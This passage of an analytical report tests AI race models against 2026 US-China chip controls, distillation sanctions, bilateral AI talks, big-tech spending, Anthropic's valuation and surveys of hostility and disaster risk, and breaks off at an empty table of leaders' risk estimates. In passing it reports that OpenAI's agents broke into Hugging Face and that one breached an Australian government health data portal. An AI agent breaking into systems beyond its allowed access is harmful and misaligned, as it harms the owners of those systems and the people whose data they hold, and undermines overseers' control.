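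The rule's substance is what a race model predicts, but it is less clear whether its timing is. Kimi K3 had come out four months earlier, and lawyers had been expecting such a rule for some time, but the politics had changed in November. Nvidia had just removed Huang, whose relationship with a woman under investigation for possible links to Chinese intelligence and chip smuggling had become a scandal. Beijing denies trying to spy on him. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions predictions that Congress would scrutinize the administration's handling of smuggling.

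The government was also divided. BIS (2026) announced the rule with the unusual remark that it was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, not by BIS. Bessent had disagreed with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions. Race models treat a state as one player with one view of the danger and the prize, but this policy depended partly on which department wrote it.

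The rule also formally ended Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on exports of model weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. This made little practical difference because the administration had already said it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. Still, the United States dropped a limit on models on the same day that it tightened controls on rented chips.

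Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. On November 30 China put export controls on certain advanced robots and their parts, citing national security. The controls might have been retaliation for the chip rule, but The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms* reports that the United States had also announced plans for 20% tariffs on Chinese goods a few days earlier. The two countries take trade measures so often that researchers can find a provocation shortly before almost any of them.

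### Copying and sanctions

American officials have also tried to stop Chinese developers from distilling American models. On July 21, 2026, five days after K3, Bessent threatened sanctions, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). That was a quick response for a government. Anthropic had made the same complaint in February, alleging more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

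In September, the FBI and two other agencies called distillation the "critical core" of how Chinese AI companies develop models. China's embassy in Washington called the accusation a deliberate attack on the country's AI industry. CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* reports the agencies' claim that the companies copied to save money and get products to market faster. Those commercial motives are odd for a race to AGI.

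The US did impose sanctions in October, but for a different reason. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* describes penalties on a start-up founded by Ding Linwei, a former Google engineer, and on a venture company accused of funding it. Ding left Google in December 2023, and a court convicted him in January 2026 of stealing trade secrets. The sanctions would have made sense as law enforcement even without K3.

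### Is China racing toward AGI?

It can be argued that China is racing, starting with its 2017 plan. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, and the Five-Year Plan that China released in March 2026 mentions "general artificial intelligence." The government is trying to build a complete domestic chip industry. Chinese models are only about half a year behind American ones, despite far less computing power. A government that intended to win would probably also avoid saying so, so China's public documents can't settle whether it is racing.

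Those documents are mostly about putting AI to use. The State Council's "AI Plus" guideline of August 2025 sets targets for adoption, not capability. It calls for smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to exceed 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Transformer notes that the guideline mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, and that the Five-Year Plan promises only to "explore development paths" toward general AI. The Chinese term translates more directly as "general-purpose" AI, which suggests something more like electricity than a machine that decides the future. China's economic planning agency has compared AI to electricity and the steam engine.

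China's spending is harder to interpret. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion by the time of the article, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. The Chinese government also has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, as a serious state effort to build AGI would probably need to do. But Chinese companies have less money and cannot buy the best chips, so they might spend this little even if they were racing as hard as they could.

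The chips in Hong Kong are more informative because the Chinese government had a choice. If it believed that AGI might arrive within two or three years and that the first country to build it would dominate, it would be unlikely to hold up 600,000 advanced chips at the border. Refusing them makes more sense for a country that expects a long contest and doesn't want to depend on a supplier that its rival controls. The refusal is therefore evidence against a short race to AGI, but it doesn't rule out a longer one.

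China's support for open-weight models points the same way. In July 2026, Xi told a conference in Shanghai that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country," and he later proposed an open-source community for the BRICS group of developing economies. A country about to overtake its rival would have reason to stop giving its models away. A country that is behind gives up less by sharing its models, since the leader has little to learn from them, and it gains users abroad. Openness could therefore suit either a country that is behind in a race or one that is looking for export customers.

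China's regulators have added rules as its developers have caught up. In April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release, they proposed requiring companies to pass a security assessment before offering generative AI to the public. The final rules, which took effect that August, require an assessment and a filing for services that could influence public opinion. Separate rules for services that imitate human companions took effect on July 15, 2026, the day before K3's release. ByteDance and Alibaba prepared to switch off customized agents that would have fallen under those rules.

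These rules slow some products down, which a government focused on speed would avoid, but their main purpose seems to be to control political content and protect users. Regulators also softened the 2023 rules before adopting them and exempted models that a company does not offer to the public, so a Chinese developer can train a very capable model without filing anything. In race-model terms, China may regulate products strictly while letting companies mostly choose their own level of safety.

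### A story told in Washington?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, calls the idea of a race for decisive advantage over China a "dangerous fiction." In Transformer, one of his co-authors draws on their joint paper to argue that technology companies have spread this idea because it helps them win contracts and avoid regulation.

In one of their examples, from 2017, Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that he was making a sales pitch. In another, from 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators after a scandal over Facebook users' data that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would cause American companies to fall behind Chinese ones. A third is OpenAI's comment on the AI Action Plan, which mentioned China more than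 30 times, including in proposals on copyright.

These examples show that companies used the race story, but they are weaker evidence of how much it changed policy. Lobbyists use whatever arguments their audience already likes, and officials in Washington had worried about China since at least 2017. Companies also used the story to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic called for tighter chip controls, while Nvidia, which wanted to sell chips, said that America wins by sharing its technology. At most one of them can have been right about how to win. Both gave officials a reason to do what suited the company, though Anthropic may also have believed its warnings.

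*Transformer* has a stake in the argument too. The article discloses that the publication's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also paid for think tanks and fellowships that the article presents as influences on Biden's controls.

Even if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that China's government isn't racing for AGI, American officials could still behave exactly as a race model predicts. The model depends on what each side believes, as the missile gap of the 1960 election showed. His argument therefore challenges the claim that both countries are racing more than the claim that one of them is. He also warns that the story of a race could be self-fulfilling. If American controls convince Chinese leaders that the United States means to shut them out, they may start racing.

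No single explanation fits American conduct well. If the government were acting as if it were in a race, its policy should change with the size of its lead, but the biggest reversals didn't follow a change in the lead. They came in January 2025, after a change of president, and in December 2025, after a meeting with Xi. Party politics, which would make policy change with elections, doesn't explain everything either, since Trump kept Biden's ban on the most advanced chips. This is probably the best evidence that American governments want to stay ahead of China, whoever is advising them.

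### Talking to the rival

In late September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence" and the Chinese government calls it AI.

An incident had just shown why such a channel might help. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Australia said that one of them had also breached a government health data portal. The incident may have added urgency, but the US and Chinese governments were already considering official talks in May, two months before the break-in, according to press reports at the time.

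In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that for the channel to work, each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be near the most the relationship would allow. His reason, that China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, is also how a race model would explain a weak agreement.

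By mid-November, Bessent said the dialogue had begun, though he also said the countries were still establishing the channel. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. At their meeting in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that a human should always take part in major military decisions that involve AI. Biden and Xi had made a narrower agreement in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

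None of this slows either country down, so it is compatible with a race. Bessent told CNBC that the agreement on military decisions had nothing to do with competition and that American companies needed to keep their lead. Two racing states would still want to avoid an accidental war. Sharing test methods could make safety easier to achieve for both, which would help in most race models. But the incident channel is for accidents and attacks, so neither government would learn from it whether the other had paused a training run. In *Racing to Ruin*, two rivals need that information before they can rely on each other to stop.

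The talks also depend on a trade relationship that could worsen quickly. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the tariff truce runs until January 10, 2027. Trump and Xi expect to meet once more before then, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

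## How large a prize do developers appear to be racing for?

American officials have disagreed about what winning the AI race would mean, and companies are uncertain too. Developers don't publish what they expect to gain by winning, so outsiders have to estimate it from what the companies spend, what investors pay for their shares and what company leaders say.

### What the largest companies spend

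In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital projects, mainly data centers and the chips inside them. That was 84% more than a year earlier, as Fitzgerald reports in *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). The four companies planned to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion for all of 2026, and Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars is likely in 2027.

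Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, add Oracle and find that the five companies' spending rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025. They estimate $1.09 trillion for 2027, though no company had issued formal plans for that year.

These totals leave out OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent computing power from some of the same companies. Anthropic has committed to about $901 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with about $71 billion due within a year, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026). Adding those commitments to the cloud companies' spending would count some data centers twice.

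### Working backward to a prize

Economists have a simple contest model that turns spending into an estimate of the prize. Suppose *n* equal rivals compete for a prize *V*, each has a chance of winning equal to its share of total spending, and nobody gets any money back. If one company spends *x* and its rivals together spend *Y*, its expected profit is

*V* × *x*/(*x* + *Y*) − *x*.

The company stops adding money when one more dollar raises its expected winnings by exactly a dollar, which happens when *VY*/(*x* + *Y*)² = 1. Since the rivals are equal, *Y* = (*n* − 1)*x*, so total spending is (*n* − 1)/*n* of the prize.

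Four rivals would therefore spend three quarters of the prize. If they spend $725 billion, which is near the low end of the companies' plans for 2026, the prize would be about $967 billion. Each company would pay about $181 billion for a one-in-four chance of winning, worth $242 billion on average.

If the race works like an auction in which everyone pays their bid but only the highest bidder wins, equal rivals together spend the whole value of the prize on average, so the same $725 billion would imply a prize of $725 billion. Other assumptions change the estimate much more.

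| Assumption | Implied prize |
|---|---|
| Four equal rivals, chances proportional to spending | $967 billion |
| Four equal rivals, highest spender wins | $725 billion |
| Same as the first, but counting only spending above the 2022 level | $767 billion |
| Two equal rivals, chances proportional to spending | $1.45 trillion |
| Four equal rivals, chances proportional to the square root of spending | $1.93 trillion |
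| Five equal rivals, counting all their spending from 2025 to 2027 | $2.78 trillion |

The real companies are not equal. The midpoints of their October spending plans are $220 billion for Amazon and $140 billion for Meta. If they differ only in how much they value winning, the first formula puts the prize at about $1.04 trillion for Amazon and $900 billion for Meta. This difference hardly affects the overall estimate, which depends much more on the assumption about how much spending improves the odds of winning. Nobody seems to have measured that effect for AI.

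### Why is this not the value of advanced AI?

Much of the spending serves customers who are already paying. Amazon's cloud business grew by 39% to $46 billion in the third quarter, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays a Financial Times report. Some of the spending has little to do with AI, since Amazon's total also includes warehouses.

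The contest model also treats the money as lost, but a company that never builds AGI still owns its data centers. Google told investors that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which last around six years. The rest went on data centers, which last seven to 40 years. If the data centers last 20 years on average, only about an eighth of a year's investment wears out in the following year. New chips could make the old ones obsolete sooner.

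The companies spend every year, so the estimate depends on how many years of spending a researcher counts toward one prize. If they are competing for a market that will last decades, their 2026 budgets may be only a small part of what they spend to win it.

Some of the rivals also own parts of others. Amazon holds 14.7% of Anthropic and Google holds 13.7%, so Google would profit if Anthropic beat it. A company with a stake in a rival has less to gain from winning than a company in the model does, although it may build data centers partly to supply that rival.

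Borrowing also weakens the link between spending and the size of the prize. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that the five companies sold $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026. If a project fails badly enough, lenders bear some of the loss, so shareholders may accept a larger gamble than the prize alone would justify. But a company may also have reached the limit of what it can raise, in which case its spending shows only that it values the prize at more than its budget. *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans* (2026) models companies that invest as much as they can to stay ahead, although the investment doesn't pay off for most of them.

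Some of the spending may be defensive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that companies may invest because falling behind would be catastrophic for them, even if they don't believe advanced AI is near. In the contest model, the prize is the difference between the payoffs from winning and losing. A company that expects to gain $300 billion if it wins and lose $667 billion of existing business if it doesn't will therefore spend as much as one that expects to gain $967 billion if it wins and lose nothing if it doesn't. Google's response to ChatGPT fits the first case better.

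Wachter and Wachter's calculation does not assume a race. They estimate that the AI sector must become about 2.7 times more productive for the last dollar of investment to break even. On its own, that would add about five percentage points to American GDP by 2030, or roughly $1.6 trillion a year at the economy's current size. They also describe gains of up to 58 points, but those depend on further jumps in productivity, to which they assign a 50% chance each year. The paper has not been peer-reviewed, and Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* points out that the calculation relies on AI companies judging their own prospects correctly. But the calculation does show that the same spending could make sense without a race.

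### What are investors paying for?

Anthropic became the first of the leading independent developers to sell shares to the public. It priced them at $83 on November 18, 2026, above its planned range of $70 to $78. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that the offering raised $81.3 billion, with another $26 billion from a private sale. At the offer price, the company was worth $1.5 trillion including staff options and restricted shares, or $1.1 trillion without them. The larger figure rose to $1.8 trillion by the end of the first day of trading.

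Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.6 billion in the same months of 2025. Results for part of a year are normally unaudited. Its annualized revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was $81 billion at the end of October. Its adjusted operating income was $1.6 billion in the first half of the year, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, investors were paying about 470 times annual profit at the first-half rate, so nearly all of the price depended on growth.

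OpenAI's figures are less certain. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) relays a Reuters report in which an unnamed source put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $50 billion, rising to $70 billion by the end of 2026. Axios, also citing unnamed sources, had already put annualized revenue near $70 billion in September. OpenAI, which declined to comment to Reuters, was reportedly seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion before new investment.

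These valuations are not estimates of the prize for building AGI, because they also depend on the value of a company's ordinary business and its chance of winning the prize. Suppose Anthropic's ordinary business is worth ten times its annualized revenue, or $810 billion. The remaining $690 billion could represent a 7% chance of winning an extra $10 trillion, or a 69% chance of winning an extra $1 trillion. If the ordinary business is worth 18.5 times revenue, which is not absurd for a company growing this fast, it accounts for the whole valuation.

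Share prices also move for reasons unrelated to the prize. The Paypers reports that prospective buyers valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in early October, and that some were considering $1.1 trillion after technology shares fell on November 5. The second figure is 45% lower, but nothing had happened in that month to make AGI 45% less valuable. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026) cites a study of 32 of the largest share offerings, which found that in more than half, the shares fell by at least 50% at some point in their first year.

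Even a correct share price would reflect only what shareholders expect to receive. A government might take over a company that built AGI, and shares would be worthless after a catastrophe. Share prices could also be high without great changes in the economy. Andrews and Farboodi note in *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) that AI companies could become very profitable by doing workers' jobs at slightly lower cost, with little effect on growth.

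### Would interest rates reveal a larger prize?

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, use interest rates to infer investors' beliefs about AI. They consider AI that either raises world economic growth above 30% a year or causes human extinction. People who expect to become much richer or to die soon have less reason to save now, so either belief should push up real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates.

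In the simplest version of Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's model, the real interest rate is found by dividing the growth rate of consumption by a number for how willing people are to shift spending over time, then adding people's impatience. If impatience is 1% and that number is 1, growth of 1% gives a real rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. The American 10-year real rate ended 2022 at 1.6%. In the forum post that became the paper, they concluded from low long-term rates that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly wrong.

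Their evidence for the mechanism is reasonable at ordinary growth rates. Across many countries, each extra percentage point of expected growth was associated with a real interest rate about half a point higher on average. In Malawi, a new AIDS treatment that lengthened lives led people to save more. But expected growth explained only a small part of the variation in real rates, and nobody has data on growth of 30%.

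Low interest rates are also weaker evidence against rapid growth than they seem. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that growth will be 30% in each of the next ten years, and otherwise expect 1%. In the same simple model, the 10-year real rate rises only from 2% to about 3%. An extra dollar is worth more if growth stays low, so bond prices mostly reflect that case. Many other things can move rates by one percentage point. In Wachter and Wachter's model, expected long-term growth rises to about 7% a year, but the safe interest rate rises by only half a percentage point because the growth is so uncertain.

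Other objections concern what growth would bring. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that economic growth can take different forms. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that new kinds of goods could keep money valuable to people however rich they became, which would leave them no reason to save less. The same would be true if people cared only about being richer than their neighbors.

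In a later test, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied US government bonds around 30 major model releases from November 2022 to December 2025. Rather than rising, long-term yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for weeks. The declines came mostly around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected AGI sooner. In a simple model, the declines mean that investors expected either slower growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome, whether disaster or unlimited wealth.

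The result is fairly strong within 15 trading days of a release, but over 30 days the effect for all releases together is no longer statistically significant once Andrews and Farboodi correct for the number of tests they ran. Falling yields also have more hopeful explanations. In The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, three economists argue that faster growth would raise tax revenue much more than government spending, so good news about AI makes government debt safer. Wealthy investors who profit from AI might also put some of their gains into bonds. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields rise after releases of open-weight models, so an average over all models could hide much of the reaction.

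Investors do seem to respond to AI progress, but bond yields can't show how large a prize they expect. Yields also can't show how much of the gain would go to the winner, which is what matters in a race model.

### What do leaders tell investors?

Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, called AI a "once in a lifetime opportunity" when he defended the company's spending to investors in October. He expected Amazon's cloud business to reach a trillion dollars in annual revenue within five to ten years. He also expected customers who bought AI to buy more ordinary storage and networking. By Fitzgerald's count, nobody mentioned superintelligence on Amazon's or Google's call. Jassy was forecasting a very large market, in which several suppliers could do well.

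Satya Nadella of Microsoft predicted on a podcast that companies would build too many data centers because "everybody's going to race" (quoted in *Strategic wealth accumulation under transformative AI*). If he is right, the industry as a whole can earn less than its total spending suggests.

At Anthropic's listing, Dario Amodei called the arrival of machine intelligence "one of the seminal moments in human history." Wachter and Wachter quote his forecast that the industry will spend "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029" on infrastructure. Neither remark implies that one company will win the whole prize. Anthropic's prospectus also warned investors that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO*.

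Talk of a single winner has been more common in dealings with governments. Altman invoked a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" when he sought public money in 2017, and the Trump administration used the phrase "global dominance" in its AI plan. Leaders may tailor their story to each audience. Investors can also sue over misleading forecasts, which gives executives a reason to keep quiet about superintelligence even if they expect it.

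### What range does the evidence support?

Spending in 2026 is consistent with a commercial prize of roughly $0.7 trillion to $2 trillion, or nearly $3 trillion if one prize has to justify three years of investment. Investors valued Anthropic alone at between $1.1 trillion and $1.8 trillion. A fair guess is therefore that companies and investors think a leading position in the AI market is worth $1 trillion to $3 trillion. The agreement between these figures supports that guess less than independent estimates would, because the same optimism drives both spending and share prices, and Amazon and Google own a large part of Anthropic.

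None of this puts an upper limit on the value of AGI. A developer that thought AGI was worth a hundred times as much might still spend only what it could borrow or earn. Leaders who want influence over the future may also value winning far more than their shareholders do.

In a race model, the size of the prize matters only relative to the loss. Under the earlier formula, if a rival holds back, racing stops being worthwhile when the risk of disaster reaches *W*/(*W* + *D*), where *W* is the gain from winning and *D* is the loss from disaster. If winning would add $1 trillion to a company worth $1.5 trillion, and a disaster would destroy the company, its shareholders would gain from racing until the risk reached 40%. If they also counted the loss of one year of American output, about $31.5 trillion, the limit would fall to 3%.

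## How hostile are the rivals, and how much danger do they see?

A competitor in a race model fears a rival's safe win as well as disaster. Asking a developer one question could reveal the size of this enmity: what is the highest risk of disaster it would accept to build AGI itself, if the alternative were letting a rival build safe AGI for certain? In Armstrong and colleagues' model, that risk equals the developer's enmity, *e*, because the rival's safe win is worth 1 − *e* and the developer's own attempt is worth 1 minus the risk. A developer with an enmity of 0.2 would let the rival win if its own project had more than a 20% chance of disaster.

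Nobody seems to have asked the people who run AI companies or governments this question. The indirect evidence includes private emails, promises, business deals and opinion polls. Much of it mixes enmity, which concerns only what happens if the rival's AI turns out to be safe, with the separate worry that the rival will be careless.

### What OpenAI's founders feared

Years before OpenAI had customers, its founders privately discussed the possibility that a rival would develop AI first. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. In a February 2016 email that OpenAI later published, Musk wrote that the chance of success at DeepMind, which Google owned, was rising every year, though it might not pass 50% within two or three years.

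Musk also wrote in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy," according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. This is closer to enmity than most public statements. Musk was worried about more than an accident, because an AI that let one person rule the world would have to work as its owner intended.

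In 2017, two other founders of OpenAI, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, told Musk that they shared his fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. Their email, which appears in Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, raised the same objection to Musk, who wanted to run OpenAI. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reports their warning that he could end up with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI." Race models assume that a company prefers its own safe victory to any other outcome, but Brockman and Sutskever thought that OpenAI's victory might be as bad as DeepMind's if the wrong person controlled OpenAI.

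The emails are poor evidence about DeepMind. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind researcher, called most of their claims about the company "absolute rubbish," according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs OpenAI is beyond any HBO show*. The emails are still evidence of hostility, which depends on what people believe about a rival, even if those beliefs are wrong. A more serious limitation is that they are about a decade old and became public through a lawsuit in which each side had reason to publish whatever helped it.

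### The promise to help a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI took almost the opposite position from the emails, promising to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The promise would typically take effect once the project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. Taken literally, it implies an enmity near 0 toward a rival with the right values, since OpenAI would give up its own victory to make the rival's safer.

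However, OpenAI could decide which rivals had the right values. It seems never to have announced that any qualified, including Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded. Outsiders also had no way to check whether the trigger had been met, because nobody can measure a company's chance of building AGI within two years.

OpenAI nonetheless used the clause to reassure the public. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* mentions the clause, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, as part of a structure meant to give the company good incentives. In April 2026, OpenAI published new principles that left the promise out (Euronews, 2026), although the old charter was still on its website in June. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the company had also dropped "safely" from its mission statement when it became a for-profit business.

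These changes remove one of the few public commitments that could have led a rival to believe OpenAI would accept losing. They don't show that OpenAI became more hostile to its rivals, because it may never have intended to use the clause.

Altman wrote that same April that AGI has a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things," and that the answer was to share the technology so that nobody had the ring. If he means that any single winner would be bad, including OpenAI, he should see less difference between winning and losing than race models usually assume. This view also suits OpenAI's commercial interest in selling AI to as many people as it can.

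### Do the companies treat each other as enemies?

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI is the clearest example of open hostility. He accused Altman and Brockman of betraying the nonprofit he had helped found, and he sought their removal and more than $100 billion for OpenAI's nonprofit arm. Two days before the trial, Brockman suggested both sides drop their claims. Musk replied that Brockman and Altman would soon be "the most hated men in America," according to Mint's *The messy courtroom drama over AI’s biggest breakup*.

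The jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, so it did not decide whether his accusations were true. OpenAI argued that he was trying to help his own company, xAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026). In June, a judge dismissed a separate suit in which xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets, The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports. Musk clearly dislikes Altman, but companies in many industries sue their competitors, and neither case shows that he would risk a disaster to stop OpenAI from building safe AGI.

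Other rivals do business with each other. Google owns part of Anthropic and rents computing power to it, and in 2025 it agreed to rent computing power to OpenAI too. Microsoft, a major shareholder in OpenAI, said in November 2025 that it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which promised to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft. A company would be unlikely to sell a rival the computing power to win if it saw that rival's victory as no better than a disaster. But it might do so for the money if it doubted the rival would ever build AGI.

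OpenAI and Anthropic have also helped each other with safety. In the summer of 2025, each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results that August. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a company with an enmity of 1 gains nothing by making a rival's AI safer. The tests are therefore evidence against extreme hostility between the two, though both companies also gained good publicity.

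Early in the same month, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Wired reported that Anthropic accused OpenAI's engineers of breaking its terms of service but said it would still allow access for safety evaluations. Anthropic was refusing to help OpenAI compete while still helping it find dangers. A company with low or moderate enmity toward a rival might do this, but so might an ordinary company protecting a product.

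### What Americans and Chinese think of each other

Surveys show that the American and Chinese publics dislike each other's countries to a similar degree. In a Chicago Council survey from July 10 to 21, 2026, Americans rated their feelings toward China at an average of 39 on a scale from 0 to 100, up from 26 in 2024 (Kafura, 2026, *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing*). In the same survey, 57% favored friendly cooperation and engagement with China, while 40% wanted to limit the growth of its power.

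On a similar scale, Chinese adults gave the United States 34. Zeller, Sexton and Liu (2026), in *Threat and Opportunity*, surveyed 2,506 of them between October 27, 2025, and January 1, 2026, and 73% agreed that the United States posed a threat to China's national security. In a trial survey of 1,428 people the previous summer, 61% had agreed. The smaller trial sample and a slight change in the question's introduction could explain some of the increase.

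Such feelings can change quickly. For *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy surveyed 2,000 Chinese adults in July and September 2025, showing some of them news reports first. People who read negative reports rated the United States 35 out of 100 on average, compared with 50 for those who read neutral reports and 41 for those who read none. A few news stories thus moved this measure of hostility by up to 15 points, whereas race models usually treat enmity as fixed. Respondents may have hesitated to depart from the official view.

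The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *What Americans Think About American Power Today* (2026) contains the poll question that comes closest to measuring enmity. Americans viewed the prospect of China overtaking the United States negatively, but 62% said their own lives would not get worse if China gained more power. YouGov interviewed 1,500 adults for the poll between November 24 and December 1, 2025, according to Newsmax's *Carnegie* (2026). People who expect their lives to continue much as before should not risk a catastrophe to stop China from gaining power.

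But the question was about power in general, and people might feel differently about China alone having superintelligence. Most Republicans and most people aged 65 or older also said their lives would get worse, and both groups have disproportionate influence over current American policy.

### Disliking a country and fearing its AI

People can dislike a country for reasons unrelated to AI. Among the Chinese adults who told Zeller and colleagues that the United States was a threat, 83% were concerned about Taiwan and 80% about American economic influence. Yet in the same survey, 68% of respondents said the two countries had common interests in technological innovation. A country might also fear a friendly country's AI if it thought the AI could escape control.

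American opinion shows the difference too. Americans have warmed toward China since 2024, but most still think the United States must develop AI faster than China does, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults from September 16 to 18. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a June survey of 3,488 adults, a smaller share, 43%, called it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. Pew asked about leading the world and CBS asked about being faster than China, which may explain part of the gap. OpenAI's agents also broke into Hugging Face between the two surveys.

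CBS News also found that people wanted AI development to slow down but not stop. The United States could slow down and stay ahead only if China slowed down too or if the American lead was large enough. Few Americans believe they have such a lead. In the Pew survey, 36% thought China was more advanced in AI and only 12% thought the United States was, although American models have led the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023. People in other countries make the same mistake. *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* (Constantin, 2026) describes a poll of 18,000 people in 15 countries, most of whom thought China was ahead in capability, though they trusted it less.

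Chinese officials also fear foreign AI. In September 2026, Chen Yixin, who runs China's Ministry of State Security, listed six risks from AI and put threats to the political system first. He warned that hostile forces could use models outside China's control to spread harmful messages, a danger that exists even if the models work as intended.

Distrust also affects how China responds to proposals for restraint. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times said that Amodei's call to slow down had a "hidden agenda" against China's AI industry, according to Vesti.bg's *Двойният страх на Китай от изкуствения интелект* (2026), which relays a Newsweek report. The suspicion had some basis, since Amodei wanted the United States to keep its lead while companies slowed down. But days later, Global Times' *GT Voice* (2026) called US-China cooperation on AI "an imperative." Chinese leaders might want a joint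 slowdown and still distrust an American company's proposal for one.

In 2019, AI researchers trusted some developers much less than others. Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked 524 machine learning researchers that year which organizations they trusted to develop AI in the public interest. The researchers trusted scientific and international organizations most, had moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and had little trust in Facebook, Chinese technology companies or national militaries. The survey is too old to show what researchers think of today's developers, and it predates Anthropic and xAI.

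### How likely do they think a disaster is?

Many people say they are worried about AI, but most surveys don't ask for a probability. In September 2026, 73% of Americans said they were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). At a Yale event that month, 93% of respondents to a quick poll, most of them chief executives, called AI safety threats real. Someone could give either answer whether they put the chance of disaster at 1% or 50%.

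Chinese respondents seem less worried. In the Tsinghua survey, people rated 17 possible threats to China from 1 to 5. Competition with the United States came first at 3.60, while uncontrolled AGI or superintelligence came 13th at 2.86, ahead of nuclear war. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at two leading Chinese universities in April 2024. Of these, 80% agreed that AI would do more good than harm, though a person can agree with that and still see a serious chance of catastrophe.

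Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. They asked some of them how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. They asked others only about such disasters resulting from people's inability to control AI, and the median was 10%. The second question covers fewer kinds of disaster, so a consistent group should have given it a lower probability. The wording of the question therefore changed the answers as much as many real differences of opinion would.

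Race models need the beliefs of the people who make the decisions, and those people have mostly shared theirs in interviews.

| Leader | Date | Stated risk | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
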